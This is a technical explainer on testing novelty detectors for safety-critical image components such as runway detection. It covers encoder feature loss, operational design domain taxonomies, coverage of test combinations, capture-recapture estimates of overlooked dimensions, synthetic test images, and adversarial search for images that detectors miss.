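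The researchers also examined methods that estimate uncertainty about the model itself, for example by training several networks and measuring how much they disagree. This uncertainty shrinks as the nominal data grows, and it would vanish with unlimited data, even though novel inputs would still exist. In a small experiment with three classes, detection did get worse as they added training data.

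The argument is strongest if "novel" means "from a different source". If the aim is instead to catch the component's mistakes, as Guérin and colleagues propose, an alarm on an ambiguous photograph may be useful even though the photograph is nominal. But a network that confidently labels a dog as a truck has failed under either definition, and no confidence threshold will catch that error without also rejecting real trucks.

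### Representation or score

A detector can miss a change because the encoder discarded the relevant feature, or because the encoder kept the feature but the score uses it poorly. Garrepalli devised a way to distinguish these two causes using "oracles", detectors that receive help no deployed detector could have.

The first step is to train a network on the known classes and freeze its encoder. A separate classifier is then trained on the frozen representation to distinguish known from novel classes, using labelled examples of both. If this classifier does badly even with labelled novel examples, the representation probably lacks the information needed to tell the classes apart. Training the encoder on the novel classes as well gives an estimate of the best that this type of network could do.

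Garrepalli ran this on CIFAR-10, with six known classes and four novel ones, and on CIFAR-100, with 80 known and 20 novel. Some networks learned only to classify, while others also learned to reconstruct the image from the same representation. The table gives AUROCs averaged over five random choices of known classes, except in the last column, which uses a single choice.

| Data and training task | Best ordinary score | Oracle score | Oracle score and oracle encoder |
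|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, classify | 0.776 | 0.905 | 0.987 |
| CIFAR-10, classify and reconstruct | 0.787 | 0.983 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-100, classify | 0.717 | 0.803 | 0.822 |
| CIFAR-100, classify and reconstruct | 0.724 | 0.828 | 0.857 |

In every row, replacing the score helps more than replacing the encoder. Garrepalli concludes that research should focus on scores, but notes that 0.828 on CIFAR-100 still indicates a serious loss of information. The first two rows also fit the feature-loss mechanism. Reconstruction rewards the encoder for keeping details that the labels don't require, and on CIFAR-10 it raised the oracle score from 0.905 to 0.983.

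These ceilings are only estimates. On the CIFAR-10 representation where one oracle reached 0.983, another that also had to identify the known class reached only 0.851. A better formula alone could not bring a deployed detector up to the oracle's score, because the oracle was trained on examples of the novel classes and learned which features distinguish them.

Knowing which feature will change makes the change much easier to detect. Suppose a representation has 1,000 independent, normally distributed features, each scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 on nominal images. The squared distance of a nominal image from the average is then about 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. Red stripes that shift a single feature by 5 standard deviations add about 25, which is well within the ordinary variation. A designer who knew to watch that feature alone would see a squared deviation of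 around 25, where 1 is typical.

Li and colleagues found this problem in four ImageNet classifiers. They used the Mahalanobis distance, which scales features by how much they normally vary, and restricted it to the directions in feature space that worked best for a given set of novel images. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But when they tested one network on other sets of novelties, the best directions for one set made detection worse on others, so a designer without examples of the novelty can't know which directions to keep.

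### Looking for what the network ignored

If detectors respond only to missing familiarity, one remedy is to measure unfamiliar content directly. Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, add a second term to the score:

*A(x)* = *F(x)* + *w G(x)*.

Here *F* is a familiarity term, the summed distance from the input's features to the two nearest training examples, and *w* sets the balance. The new term *G* estimates how much of the input the network left unused. It relies on a special type of network, called B-cos, whose whole computation on a given input reduces to multiplication by one set of weights, *θ(x)*. These weights show which parts of the input contributed to the result, and

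*G(x)* = 1 − cos(angle between *θ(x)* and *x*).

The toy component is already linear, so its weights are (1.5, 0) for every input. Clear white stripes at (2, 0) point in the same direction as the weights, so *G* = 0. Clear red stripes at (2, 5) point mostly along the second axis, so *G* = 1 − 2/√29, or about 0.63. *G* therefore separates the two patches, which were indistinguishable in *z*.

The gains on real images were modest. Across eight benchmarks, the method's AUROCs average 0.946, against 0.939 for the best earlier method. (Sivaprasad and Fritz report an average of 0.953, which doesn't match their eight results.) Some hard cases improved more. With dogs as the normal class and wolves as the anomaly, adding *G* raised performance from 0.78 to 0.91, but with trucks and pickup trucks, performance stayed at 0.83. On photographs of manufacturing defects, the method reached 0.893, well below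 the 0.991 of a specialised method that compares images patch by patch.

Sivaprasad and Fritz also claim about 40 percent fewer errors, but it is unclear which kind, since they refer to false negatives in the abstract and false positives in the results. They chose the thresholds with an oracle.

For new kinds of object, Sivaprasad and Fritz compute *G* from features in a later layer instead of from pixels, so *G* also cannot reflect anything the earlier layers have discarded.

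### What broad pretraining adds

The main reply to the feature-loss argument is that a network can learn features from data outside its task. Engineers can first train it on a large, varied collection of images, a step called pretraining, and then adapt it to runways. If that collection comes from the web, it will contain plenty of red and white paint, although no runway in the training set has red stripes.

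Dietterich and Guyer's results support a limited version of this idea. They took ten classes of CIFAR-100 as known and ten as novel, then compared a network trained only on the known classes with one also trained on the other 80. Training on the extra classes raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886. However, novel images still activated fewer features than known ones, and Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 0.588 on the network trained on all 90 classes. The extra classes seem to have made the detector better at recognising familiar objects without making it respond to new content.

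Li and colleagues tested DINOv2, a vision model pretrained on internet-scale data. The table compares its largest version with ResNet-50, an older, smaller network trained on ImageNet. It shows each model's miss rate with the largest-logit score at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent.

| Novel images | ResNet-50 | Largest DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Classes outside ImageNet's thousand | 80.4% | 44.8% |
| Textures | 54.4% | 34.4% |

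This is a substantial improvement, but the two models also differ in size and design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. Even the better model missed more than a third of the textures and almost half of the new classes.

Li and colleagues trained a linear oracle on known and novel examples to find out how much of the remaining error lay in the representation. With the largest DINOv2 model, the oracle's AUROC on the new classes was below 0.95. They call the shortfall irreducible and report that it shrinks extremely slowly as models grow. "Irreducible" is too strong for a linear test, since a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses. But the best practical detector scored well below the oracle, and the researchers closed much of that gap by selecting the relevant directions for it.

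Li and colleagues also compared 54 models with different designs and pretraining data. Those with higher ImageNet accuracy generally detected novelties better, but among the most accurate models, pretraining data mattered more. Some of the largest improvements came from models whose pretraining images included the source of the supposedly novel test images, so they are weak evidence of how well a model would detect novelties that nobody has collected.

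More features can also make detection worse. Sivaprasad and Fritz cite earlier theoretical and experimental work showing that making features more expressive eventually reduces sensitivity to anomalies. The calculation with 1,000 features shows one reason this could happen.

Researchers are still designing better scores for existing features. In *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) score an input by how much it would increase the diversity of the training set's features. They report that this often matches or beats the best earlier methods on several network designs, even with only 1 percent of the training data. The score uses the features just before the final layer and the class probabilities computed from them. It may make better use of those features, but it can't recover information the encoder discarded, so two images with identical features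 still get identical scores.

The National Academies committee describes the current approach as training on as much diverse data as possible, with no guarantee that this will work. Engineers can still use Garrepalli's method to check whether an encoder captures a particular change, provided someone has thought of that change. The runway team could recolour the stripes red in some of its images, pass these and the originals through the frozen encoder, and train a simple classifier on the outputs to tell them apart. If the classifier fails on held-out images, the team should suspect the encoder before spending time on a new score or threshold. If it succeeds, the encoder's output contains the information, but the team still has to check whether the detector's own score responds to it.

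## Listing the ways inputs can vary

Engineers can check whether an encoder captures a change only after someone has thought of that change, so they need a list of the ways inputs can differ. The list limits all their later work, because they can't synthesise or hold out a kind of novelty that no one has identified. The National Academies committee wants designers to build the list both top-down, from an analysis of where the system will operate, and bottom-up, from the data they have already collected.

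### From scenarios to named ranges

Top-down work starts with a scenario catalogue, which divides the operating conditions into situations the system must handle. The committee's examples for a car include turning right across a pedestrian crossing and merging onto an expressway. A catalogue for the runway component might include an approach with the sun low ahead and an approach to a freshly repainted runway.

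A scenario usually mixes several kinds of variation, and a taxonomy helps to separate them. Khastgir (2020), in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, set out a taxonomy for self-driving vehicles, which the British standards body BSI published as PAS 1883. Its three main branches are scenery (things that don't move), environmental conditions, and dynamic elements such as traffic. Each branch divides further until its parts are measurable. Under weather, for example, developers state rainfall in millimetres per hour, and Khastgir suggests bands for light rain (below 2.5), moderate rain (2.5 to 7.6), heavy rain (7.6 to 50) and two heavier levels. Under illumination, they state the sun's height and whether it is in front of, behind or beside the vehicle.

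An operational design domain (ODD) that names a category without qualification includes everything in that category, so allowing "particulates" means allowing fog, dust, smoke and volcanic ash. Most developers will want narrower limits. One trial of a driverless vehicle in a London park, for example, allowed wind up to 15 metres per second, rain up to 10 millimetres per hour, and light or moderate snow.

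Khastgir warns that a simple checklist can miss dependencies between conditions. A system might be allowed on motorways only when it isn't raining, but a table with separate rows for motorways and rain has no place to record that restriction.

PAS 1883 contributed to the international standard ISO 34503, and BSI (2025) has since turned PAS 1883 into guidance on applying that standard. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023) requires developers to compare their test scenarios with the operational design domain (ODD) to see how much of it the tests cover. It also calls for tests outside the ODD, to ensure that nobody can misuse the system there.

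A list made for roads needs changes to suit an aircraft. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) groups the parameters of an aviation ODD as environmental, operational and system health. Environmental parameters include weather and image blur, and operational ones include altitude and pitch. System health covers wear and failures, so for the runway component it would include dirt on the camera lens.

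Hazard analysis adds dimensions that general taxonomies lack. Safety engineers start from a possible harm, look for its causes, and judge how likely each cause is and how severe the harm would be. For example, the aircraft might line up with the wrong strip of pavement because a taxiway runs parallel to the runway, new asphalt lies beside the old, or glare hides the stripes. Each cause suggests a dimension to vary, such as the contrast between the runway and the pavement next to it. The severity of the harm helps engineers decide which dimensions to test most finely.

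The result should be a set of named dimensions with ranges. For the landing task, Dario and colleagues give exact ranges for six parameters of position and attitude:

| Parameter | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Along-track distance | Distance from the aiming point | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical path angle | Steepness of the approach | −3.8° to −2.2° |
| Lateral path angle | Angle to the side of the centreline | −4° to 4° |
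| Roll | Tilt to the left or right | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | Nose up or down | −8° to 0° |
| Yaw | Nose to the left or right | −10° to 10° |

A short program can check a whole dataset against ranges like these. Dario and colleagues used one to cut the 12,212 training images to the 7,868 inside the stated domain.

Even those images were shown to meet only part of the ODD, because the dataset does not record weather or lighting. A team that adds a dimension to its list should therefore record that dimension's value for every image. The check also covers only the listed dimensions. The 7,868 images cover a wide range of distances and angles but show only 27 runways, so paint, pavement and surroundings vary far less than the aircraft's position.

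### What collected data can reveal

Bottom-up analysis looks for variation that is present in the data but absent from the list. For example, a team might find that images from several airports have a slight colour cast that nobody had thought to mention. The committee suggests starting with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that finds the direction in which the data varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. If *C* is the covariance matrix of the data, PCA finds the directions *v* for which

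*Cv* = *λv*,

where *λ* is the variance along *v*.

The toy component from the previous section shows that PCA misses properties that don't vary in the training data. Its training patches had stripe contrasts of −2, −1, 1 and 2, and all had a redness of 0. PCA therefore finds a variance of 2.5 along the contrast axis and 0 along the redness axis. An engineer who kept only the directions with some variance would drop colour from the list, which the network also leaves out.

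In two dimensions, an engineer could notice the direction with zero variance and ask whether paint might ever be red. Real images have too many such directions to check this way. A set of 6,410 training images can vary in at most 6,409 independent directions, while a greyscale image of 2,448 by 2,648 pixels has about 6.5 million. Almost all the remaining directions are meaningless patterns of pixels, and PCA can't pick out the few that might one day appear in images of an airport. The directions it does find may also be hard to name, since one component could mix the runway's size with the brightness of the fields. The committee therefore calls PCA only a start and asks for tools that describe variation at several levels, from raw signals up to meaning.

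Data can also help when engineers know the dimensions but not the shape of the region that the system occupies. Six separate ranges describe a box, and an aircraft may never visit some of its corners. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, build the region from observed operating conditions. Each observation *xᵢ*, called an anchor, gives nearby points an affinity between 0 and 1:

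*αᵢ(x)* = exp( −½ Σₖ ((*xₖ* − *xᵢₖ*) / *wᵢₖ*)² ).

Here *k* runs over the dimensions and *wᵢₖ* is the width of the anchor's influence in dimension *k*. The method sets the widths from the spacing of the data, so an isolated anchor has less reach than one with close neighbours. The affinities of all *N* anchors then combine into one:

*α(x)* = 1 − (1 − *α₁(x)*)(1 − *α₂(x)*) … (1 − *α_N(x)*).

A point is inside the domain if

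*α(x)* ≥ *ζ*,

where *ζ* is the membership threshold.

For example, suppose the input has one dimension and the anchors are at 0 and 2, each with a width of 1. A point at 1 has an affinity of 0.61 to each anchor, so its combined affinity is 1 − 0.39², or about 0.85. A point at 4 has a combined affinity of about 0.14. With *ζ* = 0.5, the method puts the point at 1 inside the domain and the point at 4 outside.

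Christensen and colleagues choose *ζ* using observations held out from the anchors. They set a limit, such as 10 percent, on the share of valid observations that the domain may wrongly exclude. The limit holds for future observations if they resemble the held-out ones.

They tested the method on two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, one that advises on vertical manoeuvres and one on horizontal. Both true domains were known, so they could draw a million test points for each part and compare the method's answers with the correct ones. Half the points came from across the parameter ranges and a little beyond, and half from near the anchors.

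| | Vertical | Horizontal |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 622,110 | 385,925 |
| Test points inside the true domain | 78.9% | 73.8% |
| Threshold *ζ* for a 10% budget | 0.9923 | 0.9861 |
| Points inside the true domain that the method accepted | 59.2% | 46.1% |

At every threshold, more than 99 percent of the points the method accepted were inside the domain. But it rejected about two-fifths of the valid points for the vertical system and more than half for the horizontal one. Many test points lay in valid regions where the method had no observations. The 10 percent budget applies only to conditions like those already observed, so these rejection rates don't contradict it.

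The kernel method works much better than the convex hull, the tightest dent-free boundary around the data. When the researchers cut a region out of the vertical system's domain, the hull wrongly accepted 54.7 percent of held-out points from that region. The kernel method accepted 4.2 percent, and 0.55 percent once it also had examples from the region.

For a novelty detector, the method has three limitations. The region it produces reflects where data is plentiful, so a dangerous condition that appears in the records counts as inside the region. The method can also be sensitive to the kernel widths when data is sparse. In a synthetic five-dimensional test with *ζ* fixed at 0.5, the region's overlap with the true domain was at most 3 percent with the default widths but up to 59 percent with narrower ones. Engineers also have to choose the dimensions in advance. If nobody records the colour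 of the stripes, a landing on red stripes has the same affinity as a landing on white ones.

### Combining the dimensions

Suppose the runway team identifies the following ten dimensions. The list is invented, and every entry is compatible with the written ODD. Each dimension has four levels, and the first is the most common in the training images.

| Dimension | Ordinary level | Other levels |
|---|---|---|
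| Stripe colour | White | Yellow, orange, red |
| Stripe wear | None | Light, moderate, heavy |
| Tyre marks on stripes | Few | Some, many, dense |
| Pavement | Grey asphalt | Black asphalt, concrete, patched |
| Surroundings | Grass | Desert, city, water |
| Sun direction | Behind | Left, right, ahead |
| Sun height | High | Medium, low, very low |
| Shadows on runway | None | Narrow, broad, broken |
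| Dirt on lens | None | Specks, streaks, film |
| Camera exposure | Normal | Dark, bright, very bright |

There are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. Even one image of each would be a large dataset, but one image is too few to measure an error rate. At 100 images per combination, the team would need more than 100 million images.

Software testers face the same explosion of combinations, and one of their remedies is pairwise testing, which covers every pair of levels from every two dimensions instead of every full combination. Ten dimensions form 45 pairs, and each pair of dimensions has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of levels, which makes 720 pairs of levels in total. A single image has a level for each of the ten dimensions, so it covers 45 of the 720, and the team needs at least 720/45 = 16 images. Sixteen would be enough only if no pair of levels appeared in two images, which is impossible with more than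 five dimensions of four levels. In practice, covering ten dimensions takes a few dozen images.

Teams that already have a test set can measure its coverage instead. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) uses a metric called *k*-projection coverage, which measures how many combinations of *k* labels appear in the data. Setting *k* = 2 gives pairwise coverage. Engineers can also use the metric to find images to add, but some of the suggestions are unrealistic, such as a sunny scene with snow and a rainbow. They have to filter the suggestions by how likely each scene is and how hard it would be to obtain.

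Pairwise coverage leaves most larger combinations untested. The ten dimensions form 120 groups of three, each with 64 combinations of levels, for a total of 7,680 triples. Each image contains 120 triples, so thirty images cover at most 3,600, less than half. A detector might handle red stripes with heavy wear, red stripes under a low sun, and heavy wear under a low sun, yet fail when all three occur together. The tests also skip values between the chosen levels, such as a shade between orange and red.

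Pairwise testing has another weakness for novelty detectors. If the levels appear equally often, the average test image has unusual values in seven or eight of the ten dimensions. A detector that raises an alarm on an image with red stripes, a dirty lens and the sun ahead may have responded only to the dirt, so it could pass the test without being able to detect red stripes. The method suits ordinary software better, because a program that fails on a certain pair of settings usually fails whatever the other settings are.

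To avoid this masking, the team can start from an ordinary image and change one or two dimensions at a time. The number of cases stays manageable:

| Design | Cases |
|---|---|
| Every combination | 1,048,576 |
| Every pair of levels, packed into as few images as possible | A few dozen |
| The ordinary case, plus every single change | 31 |
| The same, plus every two changes together | 436 |

The 31 single-change cases are the natural place to begin because they show whether the detector responds to each dimension at all. Each case still needs many images from different runways and positions. Covering the positions alone requires a lot of data. Dividing each of the six landing parameters into four bands gives 4⁶ = 4,096 cells, so the 6,410 training images average about 1.6 per cell. Even if the images were distributed uniformly at random, about a fifth of the cells would be empty.

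Kaakai and colleagues call an input an edge case when exactly one parameter is at the limit of its range, for instance an otherwise ordinary view from exactly 3 nautical miles. Corner cases inside the domain lie at its vertices, and a box with six ranges has 2⁶ = 64 vertices. The ODD requires the whole runway to be in the picture, so it may exclude some of them, such as those that combine an extreme yaw with an extreme lateral angle.

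Sahu and Carlan accept that many inputs will remain untested under any design, and they propose a runtime monitor to catch them. This is reasonable for testing the runway network. But when the component under test is the novelty detector, the system has no further protection against untested inputs unless another monitor happens to catch them.

### Estimating how much is missing

These counts cover only the ten listed dimensions. If the list is missing a dimension, full coverage of the ten will not reveal it. ISO concedes that no practical ODD definition covers everything that can occur where a system is deployed.

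Kaakai and colleagues define a novel input as one that lies inside the ODD as written but would lie outside it if the engineers had included a parameter they left out. Red stripes fit this definition if the ODD doesn't mention paint. Once the team adds stripe colour, with white as the only permitted value, the same image becomes an ODD violation, which a rule can describe. A missing parameter can also make valid inputs look wrong. In their example, engineers specify a component for take-off at speeds up to Mach 0.4, but heavy cargo aircraft often exceed this. Either the engineers meant to exclude cargo aircraft or they overlooked them when writing the requirements.

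The National Academies committee proposes checking the list before deployment by having several teams draw up the requirements independently. Good agreement between the teams is an important sign that the requirements are valid. The committee also wants the team that verifies the system to write its own data requirements, separately from the designers.

The committee does not say how to measure agreement, but ecologists have a method that fits. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, they catch some, mark them, release them, and later count how many of a second catch carry marks. This is called capture-recapture. Here the "fish" are dimensions of variability and the two catches are the two teams' lists. If the lists have *n₁* and *n₂* entries and share *m*, the estimated total is

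*N̂* = *n₁n₂* / *m*.

Suppose team A lists 20 dimensions, team B lists 24, and 16 are on both lists. Team B found 16 of A's 20, or 80 percent. If B was equally good at finding the dimensions A missed, its 24 entries are 80 percent of all the dimensions, so the total is 24/0.8 = 30. Together the teams have found 20 + 24 − 16 = 28, which leaves an estimated two missing.

Chance has a large effect on the estimate when the lists are this short. If the teams had shared 14 entries instead of 16, the estimate would be 34, with four missing. The estimate also depends on which entries are judged to match. For example, "faded paint" and "low stripe contrast" could count as one dimension or two.

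A more serious problem is that the formula assumes the second team is equally likely to find a dimension whether or not the first team found it. Dimensions that are hard to think of break this assumption, just as fish that avoid nets do when the formula is used to count fish. Suppose there are 40 dimensions, 20 obvious and 20 obscure, and each team finds 90 percent of the obvious ones and 10 percent of the obscure ones. On average, each list has 18 + 2 = 20 entries. The expected overlap is 20 × 0.9² + 20 × 0.1² = 16.4, so the estimate is about 400/16.4 = 24.4. Together the teams have found 23.6 dimensions on average, so the estimate implies that less than one is missing, when about 16 are.

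In general, if *p* and *q* are the two teams' chances of finding a given dimension, the estimate is roughly

*N̂* ≈ *N* × (mean of *p*)(mean of *q*) / (mean of *pq*),

where *N* is the true total and the means are over all dimensions. When the same dimensions are easy for both teams, the mean of *pq* exceeds the product of the separate means, and the estimate is too low. In the extreme case, a dimension that neither team could have thought of has no effect on the lists or on the estimate.

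Engineering teams are likely to share blind spots because they have similar training and read the same accident reports. A shared taxonomy adds to this problem, because two teams that both work through PAS 1883 will agree on rain, wind and the direction of the sun, and this agreement is no evidence that they have found the dimensions outside it. The comparison would be more informative if one team worked top-down from hazards and the other worked bottom-up from collected images, with pilots or airport staff on one team and camera engineers on the other. The calculation should exclude entries taken directly from a shared taxonomy.

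Even then, the estimate is safer to use as a warning that dimensions are missing than as evidence that the list is complete. If two competent teams list 20 and 24 dimensions and share only 8, the formula gives 60 dimensions, of which they have found 36, so they have a strong reason to keep looking. An estimate of 30 with 28 found doesn't justify claiming that the list is 93 percent complete. Khastgir requires an ODD definition to be extensible so that stakeholders can add attributes later. A list of dimensions needs to be extensible too, since operation will probably expose some that neither team wrote down.

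## Making test inputs that vary in those ways

Once the runway team has a list of dimensions, it needs images that vary along them. Red stripes are hard to find, and flying hundreds of approaches in thickening fog would be dangerous and expensive. Testers therefore make most of these images with software, using four main methods.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What the tester controls |
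|---|---|---|---|
| Graded corruption | An existing image | The same image, damaged | The type and severity of the damage |
| Simulator | A description of a scene | A rendered image with exact labels | Every parameter the simulator has |
| Generative model | An image or its outline, and a text prompt | A new or edited image | Whatever the prompt can describe |
| Search | A detector and an adjustable image generator | The novel images with the lowest novelty scores | The range of images to search |

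### Graded corruptions

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced 15 image corruptions, each at five levels of severity. They include random noise, several kinds of blur, weather such as snow and fog, and digital faults such as pixelation. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied all 75 combinations to ImageNet photographs kept out of training, and discouraged others from training on the corruptions.

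The method takes little effort and alters the image only by adding damage. The runway's corners stay in place, so the existing labels remain correct, and the tester can track the detector's score on one image as the damage gets more severe.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also made sequences of more than 30 frames in which an image changes slightly at each step, and counted how often a network's prediction changed between frames. The same count would be useful for testing a novelty detector for landings, since a pilot could hardly use an alarm that flickers on and off as the light changes.

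Severity levels aren't comparable across corruptions. Fog often hides an object more than a change in brightness does, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divided each network's errors by those of an older network on the same corruption. *SwordBench* (2026), a later benchmark that uses these corruptions, reports that one vision model's accuracy began to fall visibly at severity 3 under Gaussian noise but only at severity 4 under shot noise, which imitates random variation in the light reaching the sensor. A tester therefore can't set severity 3 as the start of novelty for every corruption.

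The runway team should also corrupt its images at full size. An earlier version of the corruption benchmark, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), found that results on images of 32 by 32 pixels did not predict robustness on larger ones.

Corruptions imitate weather poorly because the software does not account for distance. It imitates fog by drawing a random cloud texture over the image, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. The National Academies committee says more generally that simple image perturbations often cannot describe changes in weather.

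### Simulators

In a simulator, the tester sets scene parameters such as the aircraft's position, the sun's height and the colour of the stripes, and the software renders the image from them. Because the software placed every object, it can also output the exact position of the runway's corners. Sahu and Carlan suggest setting simulator parameters to produce specific test cases, such as a combination that a coverage metric shows is missing.

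The simulator also knows the distance to each point, so it can apply the standard physical model of fog. If *J* is a point's colour in clear air, *A* is the colour of the fog and *d* is the distance, the camera records

*I* = *Jt* + *A*(1 − *t*), with *t* = e^(−*βd*),

where *β* is the fog's density. The fraction *t* is the share of contrast that survives. Visibility *V* is roughly the distance at which 5 percent survives, which gives

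*t* = 0.05^(*d*/*V*).

Suppose visibility is 5 kilometres and a runway extends from 1 to 4 kilometres from the camera. The near end keeps 55 percent of its contrast and the far end only 9 percent. A cloud texture drawn on the flat image would not reproduce this difference.

A simulator can vary only what its developers built into it. With the imagery behind the runway dataset, for instance, engineers can move the camera, but each runway appears with the paint it had when someone photographed it. Adding another dimension of variation takes work and expert knowledge, and even a detailed model may produce images that don't look like those from a real camera.

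### Generative models

With a generative model, the tester describes the change in words. In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023) used Stable Diffusion to test 40 networks that label every pixel of a street scene, all trained on the same set of street images. Stable Diffusion turns random noise into an image in small steps, guided by a text prompt.

To change the weather, the researchers first trained an add-on that makes Stable Diffusion follow a map of where the roads, cars and people are. They then supplied the map from an existing image, with a caption ending in a phrase such as "in fog" or "in snow". Stable Diffusion generated a new image to fit, and the map served as the correct answer for that image. The researchers needed no street images from the new conditions, although Stable Diffusion had already been trained on a huge range of pictures.

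To insert an unknown object, they erased a square from a street image and had the model fill it with one of 42 things, from an armchair to a zebra. They then added light noise to the whole picture and removed it, which helped the object blend in. The runway team could add an unfamiliar vehicle this way, but it would need a smaller square, because the researchers' squares measured between a quarter and half of the image's shorter side, far larger than a distant truck would appear.

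Fog allows a direct comparison of the methods, because real photographs of foggy streets exist. Loiseau and colleagues measured how strongly the 40 networks' accuracy on each set of test images correlated with their accuracy in real fog.

| Test images | Correlation with accuracy in real fog |
|---|---|
| Fog from the corruption software | 0.70 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.77 |
| Clear photographs, unmodified | 0.78 |
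| Physics-based fog simulator | 0.82 |
| SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion | 0.89 |

Images with the fog corruption were a worse guide than clear photographs, and images from the smaller diffusion model were no better than clear photographs. Synthetic images had a larger advantage in conditions further from the training data. At night, the smaller model's correlation was 0.85, more than twice that of the clear daytime photographs. About 500 synthetic images were enough for a stable result.

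These correlations concern the accuracy of the networks, not of novelty detectors. They also measure only whether synthetic images rank the networks correctly, while a safety engineer needs to know the actual miss rates. If three detectors missed 10, 20 and 30 percent of real novelties but only 1, 2 and 3 percent of synthetic ones, the correlation would be 1, yet the synthetic test would underestimate every miss rate by a factor of ten.

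A generative model can also change things that the prompt didn't mention. If the runway team asks for red stripes, the model might also darken the asphalt or shift the runway by a few pixels. A simulator avoids this problem because each parameter changes only what its developers connected to it.

### Deciding where novelty begins

Fog thickens gradually, and no particular density makes an image novel. Before running a test, the team has to decide which images the detector must accept, which it must reject, and which it may treat either way.

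The runway component's written ODD requires clear daylight but doesn't specify a visibility. Suppose the team defines "clear" as visibility of at least 10 kilometres and requires the detector to accept images taken in those conditions. The detector must reject images at any visibility where the network's share of correct boxes falls more than 10 percentage points below its clear-weather figure. Between these limits, either response is acceptable. Rejecting an image does little harm because the system should not be landing in such weather, and accepting it is tolerable because the network still works.

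The table applies these rules to approaches seen from 1 nautical mile. The contrast figures come from the fog formula, while the shares of correct boxes and the alarm rates are invented.

| Visibility | Stripe contrast left | Correct boxes | Label | Alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km | 76% | 80% | Must accept | 4% |
| 10 km | 57% | 79% | Must accept | 8% |
| 5 km | 33% | 74% | Either | 40% |
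| 2 km | 6% | 20% | Must reject | 90% |
| 1 km | 0.4% | 0% | Must reject | 100% |

With equal numbers of images in each row, the false-alarm rate is 6 percent and the miss rate is 5 percent. Labelling the 5-kilometre images "must accept" would raise the false-alarm rate to 17 percent, and labelling them "must reject" would raise the miss rate to 23 percent. Only the labels differ between these cases, so the team should finalize them before it sees any scores. It should also report the alarm rate for the "either" images separately, because a wide enough "either" band would make almost any detector look good.

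Very thick fog can also make a detector look better than it is. *SwordBench* excluded severity 5 from its tests because the damage often hid the object completely. A novelty test should keep such images, since the detector has to reject them, but they are easy cases. If the team added hundreds of blank white images to the last row, the average miss rate would approach zero even though the detector had not improved at 2 kilometres.

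The distance to the runway also affects the label. With visibility of 2 kilometres, the stripes keep about 0.02 percent of their contrast at 3 nautical miles but 80 percent at 0.08 nautical miles. The network could therefore fail at the longer distance and succeed at the shorter one in the same fog. The team should set labels for combinations of visibility and distance, and recheck the "must reject" limit whenever it retrains the network.

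It also helps to record what caused the change. Ferreira and colleagues separate sensor faults from changes in outside conditions because the remedies differ. A backup camera might fix blur from a damaged lens, but it would not help in fog.

### Searching for images the detector misses

Tests at chosen levels can miss a detector's weak points. In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022) search for those points automatically with a method they call Evaluation via Generation.

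The tester first needs a generator *g* that turns a short list of settings *u* into a novel image *g(u)*. Yoon and colleagues used three generators. One moves, rotates and stretches an existing image, and another changes its brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. The third is a generative adversarial network (GAN) trained on novel images, and it combines their features into new images.

The search should concentrate on settings whose images get low novelty scores, since those are the likely misses. The researchers therefore define an "adversarial distribution" over the settings:

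*p(u)* = exp(−*s*(*g(u)*)/*T*) / *Z*,

where *s* is the novelty score, *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the temperature *T* controls how strongly the distribution favours low scores. As *T* approaches zero, nearly all the probability gathers on the image with the lowest score.

Calculating *Z* would mean scoring every possible image, so the researchers draw samples with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which doesn't need it:

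1. Start from some settings *u* and score the image.
2. Change the settings by a small random amount and score the new image.
3. If the new score is lower, move to the new settings. If it is higher by an amount Δ, move there anyway with probability exp(−Δ/*T*).
4. Repeat many times, and keep the image with the lowest score.

With *T* = 1, the search accepts an increase of 0.5 about 61 percent of the time and an increase of 3 about 5 percent of the time. Accepting some worse images lets it leave a region where every small change worsens the score but a better image exists elsewhere. The algorithm needs only the detector's score, so it works even if the tester can't inspect the detector's internals.

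Yoon and colleagues ran 5,000 searches of 2,000 steps each. The nominal images were CIFAR-10's small photographs of animals and vehicles, and the novel images showed house numbers. At least seven published detectors were near-perfect on the original house numbers. The table gives their AUROCs on those images and on the lowest-scoring images the searches found.

| Detector and its basis | Original | Moved or stretched | Recoloured | GAN |
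|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSI: features learned without labels, several scores | 0.998 | 0.940 | 0.992 | 0.893 |
| ROWL: classifier with added background classes | 0.997 | 0.675 | 0.969 | 0.659 |
| OE: classifier trained to be unsure about outliers | 0.997 | 0.751 | 0.953 | 0.620 |
| ATOM: classifier trained on selected outliers | 0.996 | 0.908 | 0.974 | 0.616 |
| SNGP: classifier designed to preserve distances | 0.994 | 0.761 | 0.892 | 0.488 |
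| MD: Mahalanobis distance in a classifier's features | 0.993 | 0.747 | 0.484 | 0.169 |
| SSD: distance in features learned without labels | 0.989 | 0.631 | 0.936 | 0.479 |

These detectors scored almost the same on the standard test but very differently in the search. The search also revealed specific weaknesses, such as MD giving low novelty scores to pink and cyan images. CSI did best in the search, and its training used changes similar to the first two kinds of variation. But it did not do well on every kind of novelty, with an AUROC of only 0.484 on generated faces.

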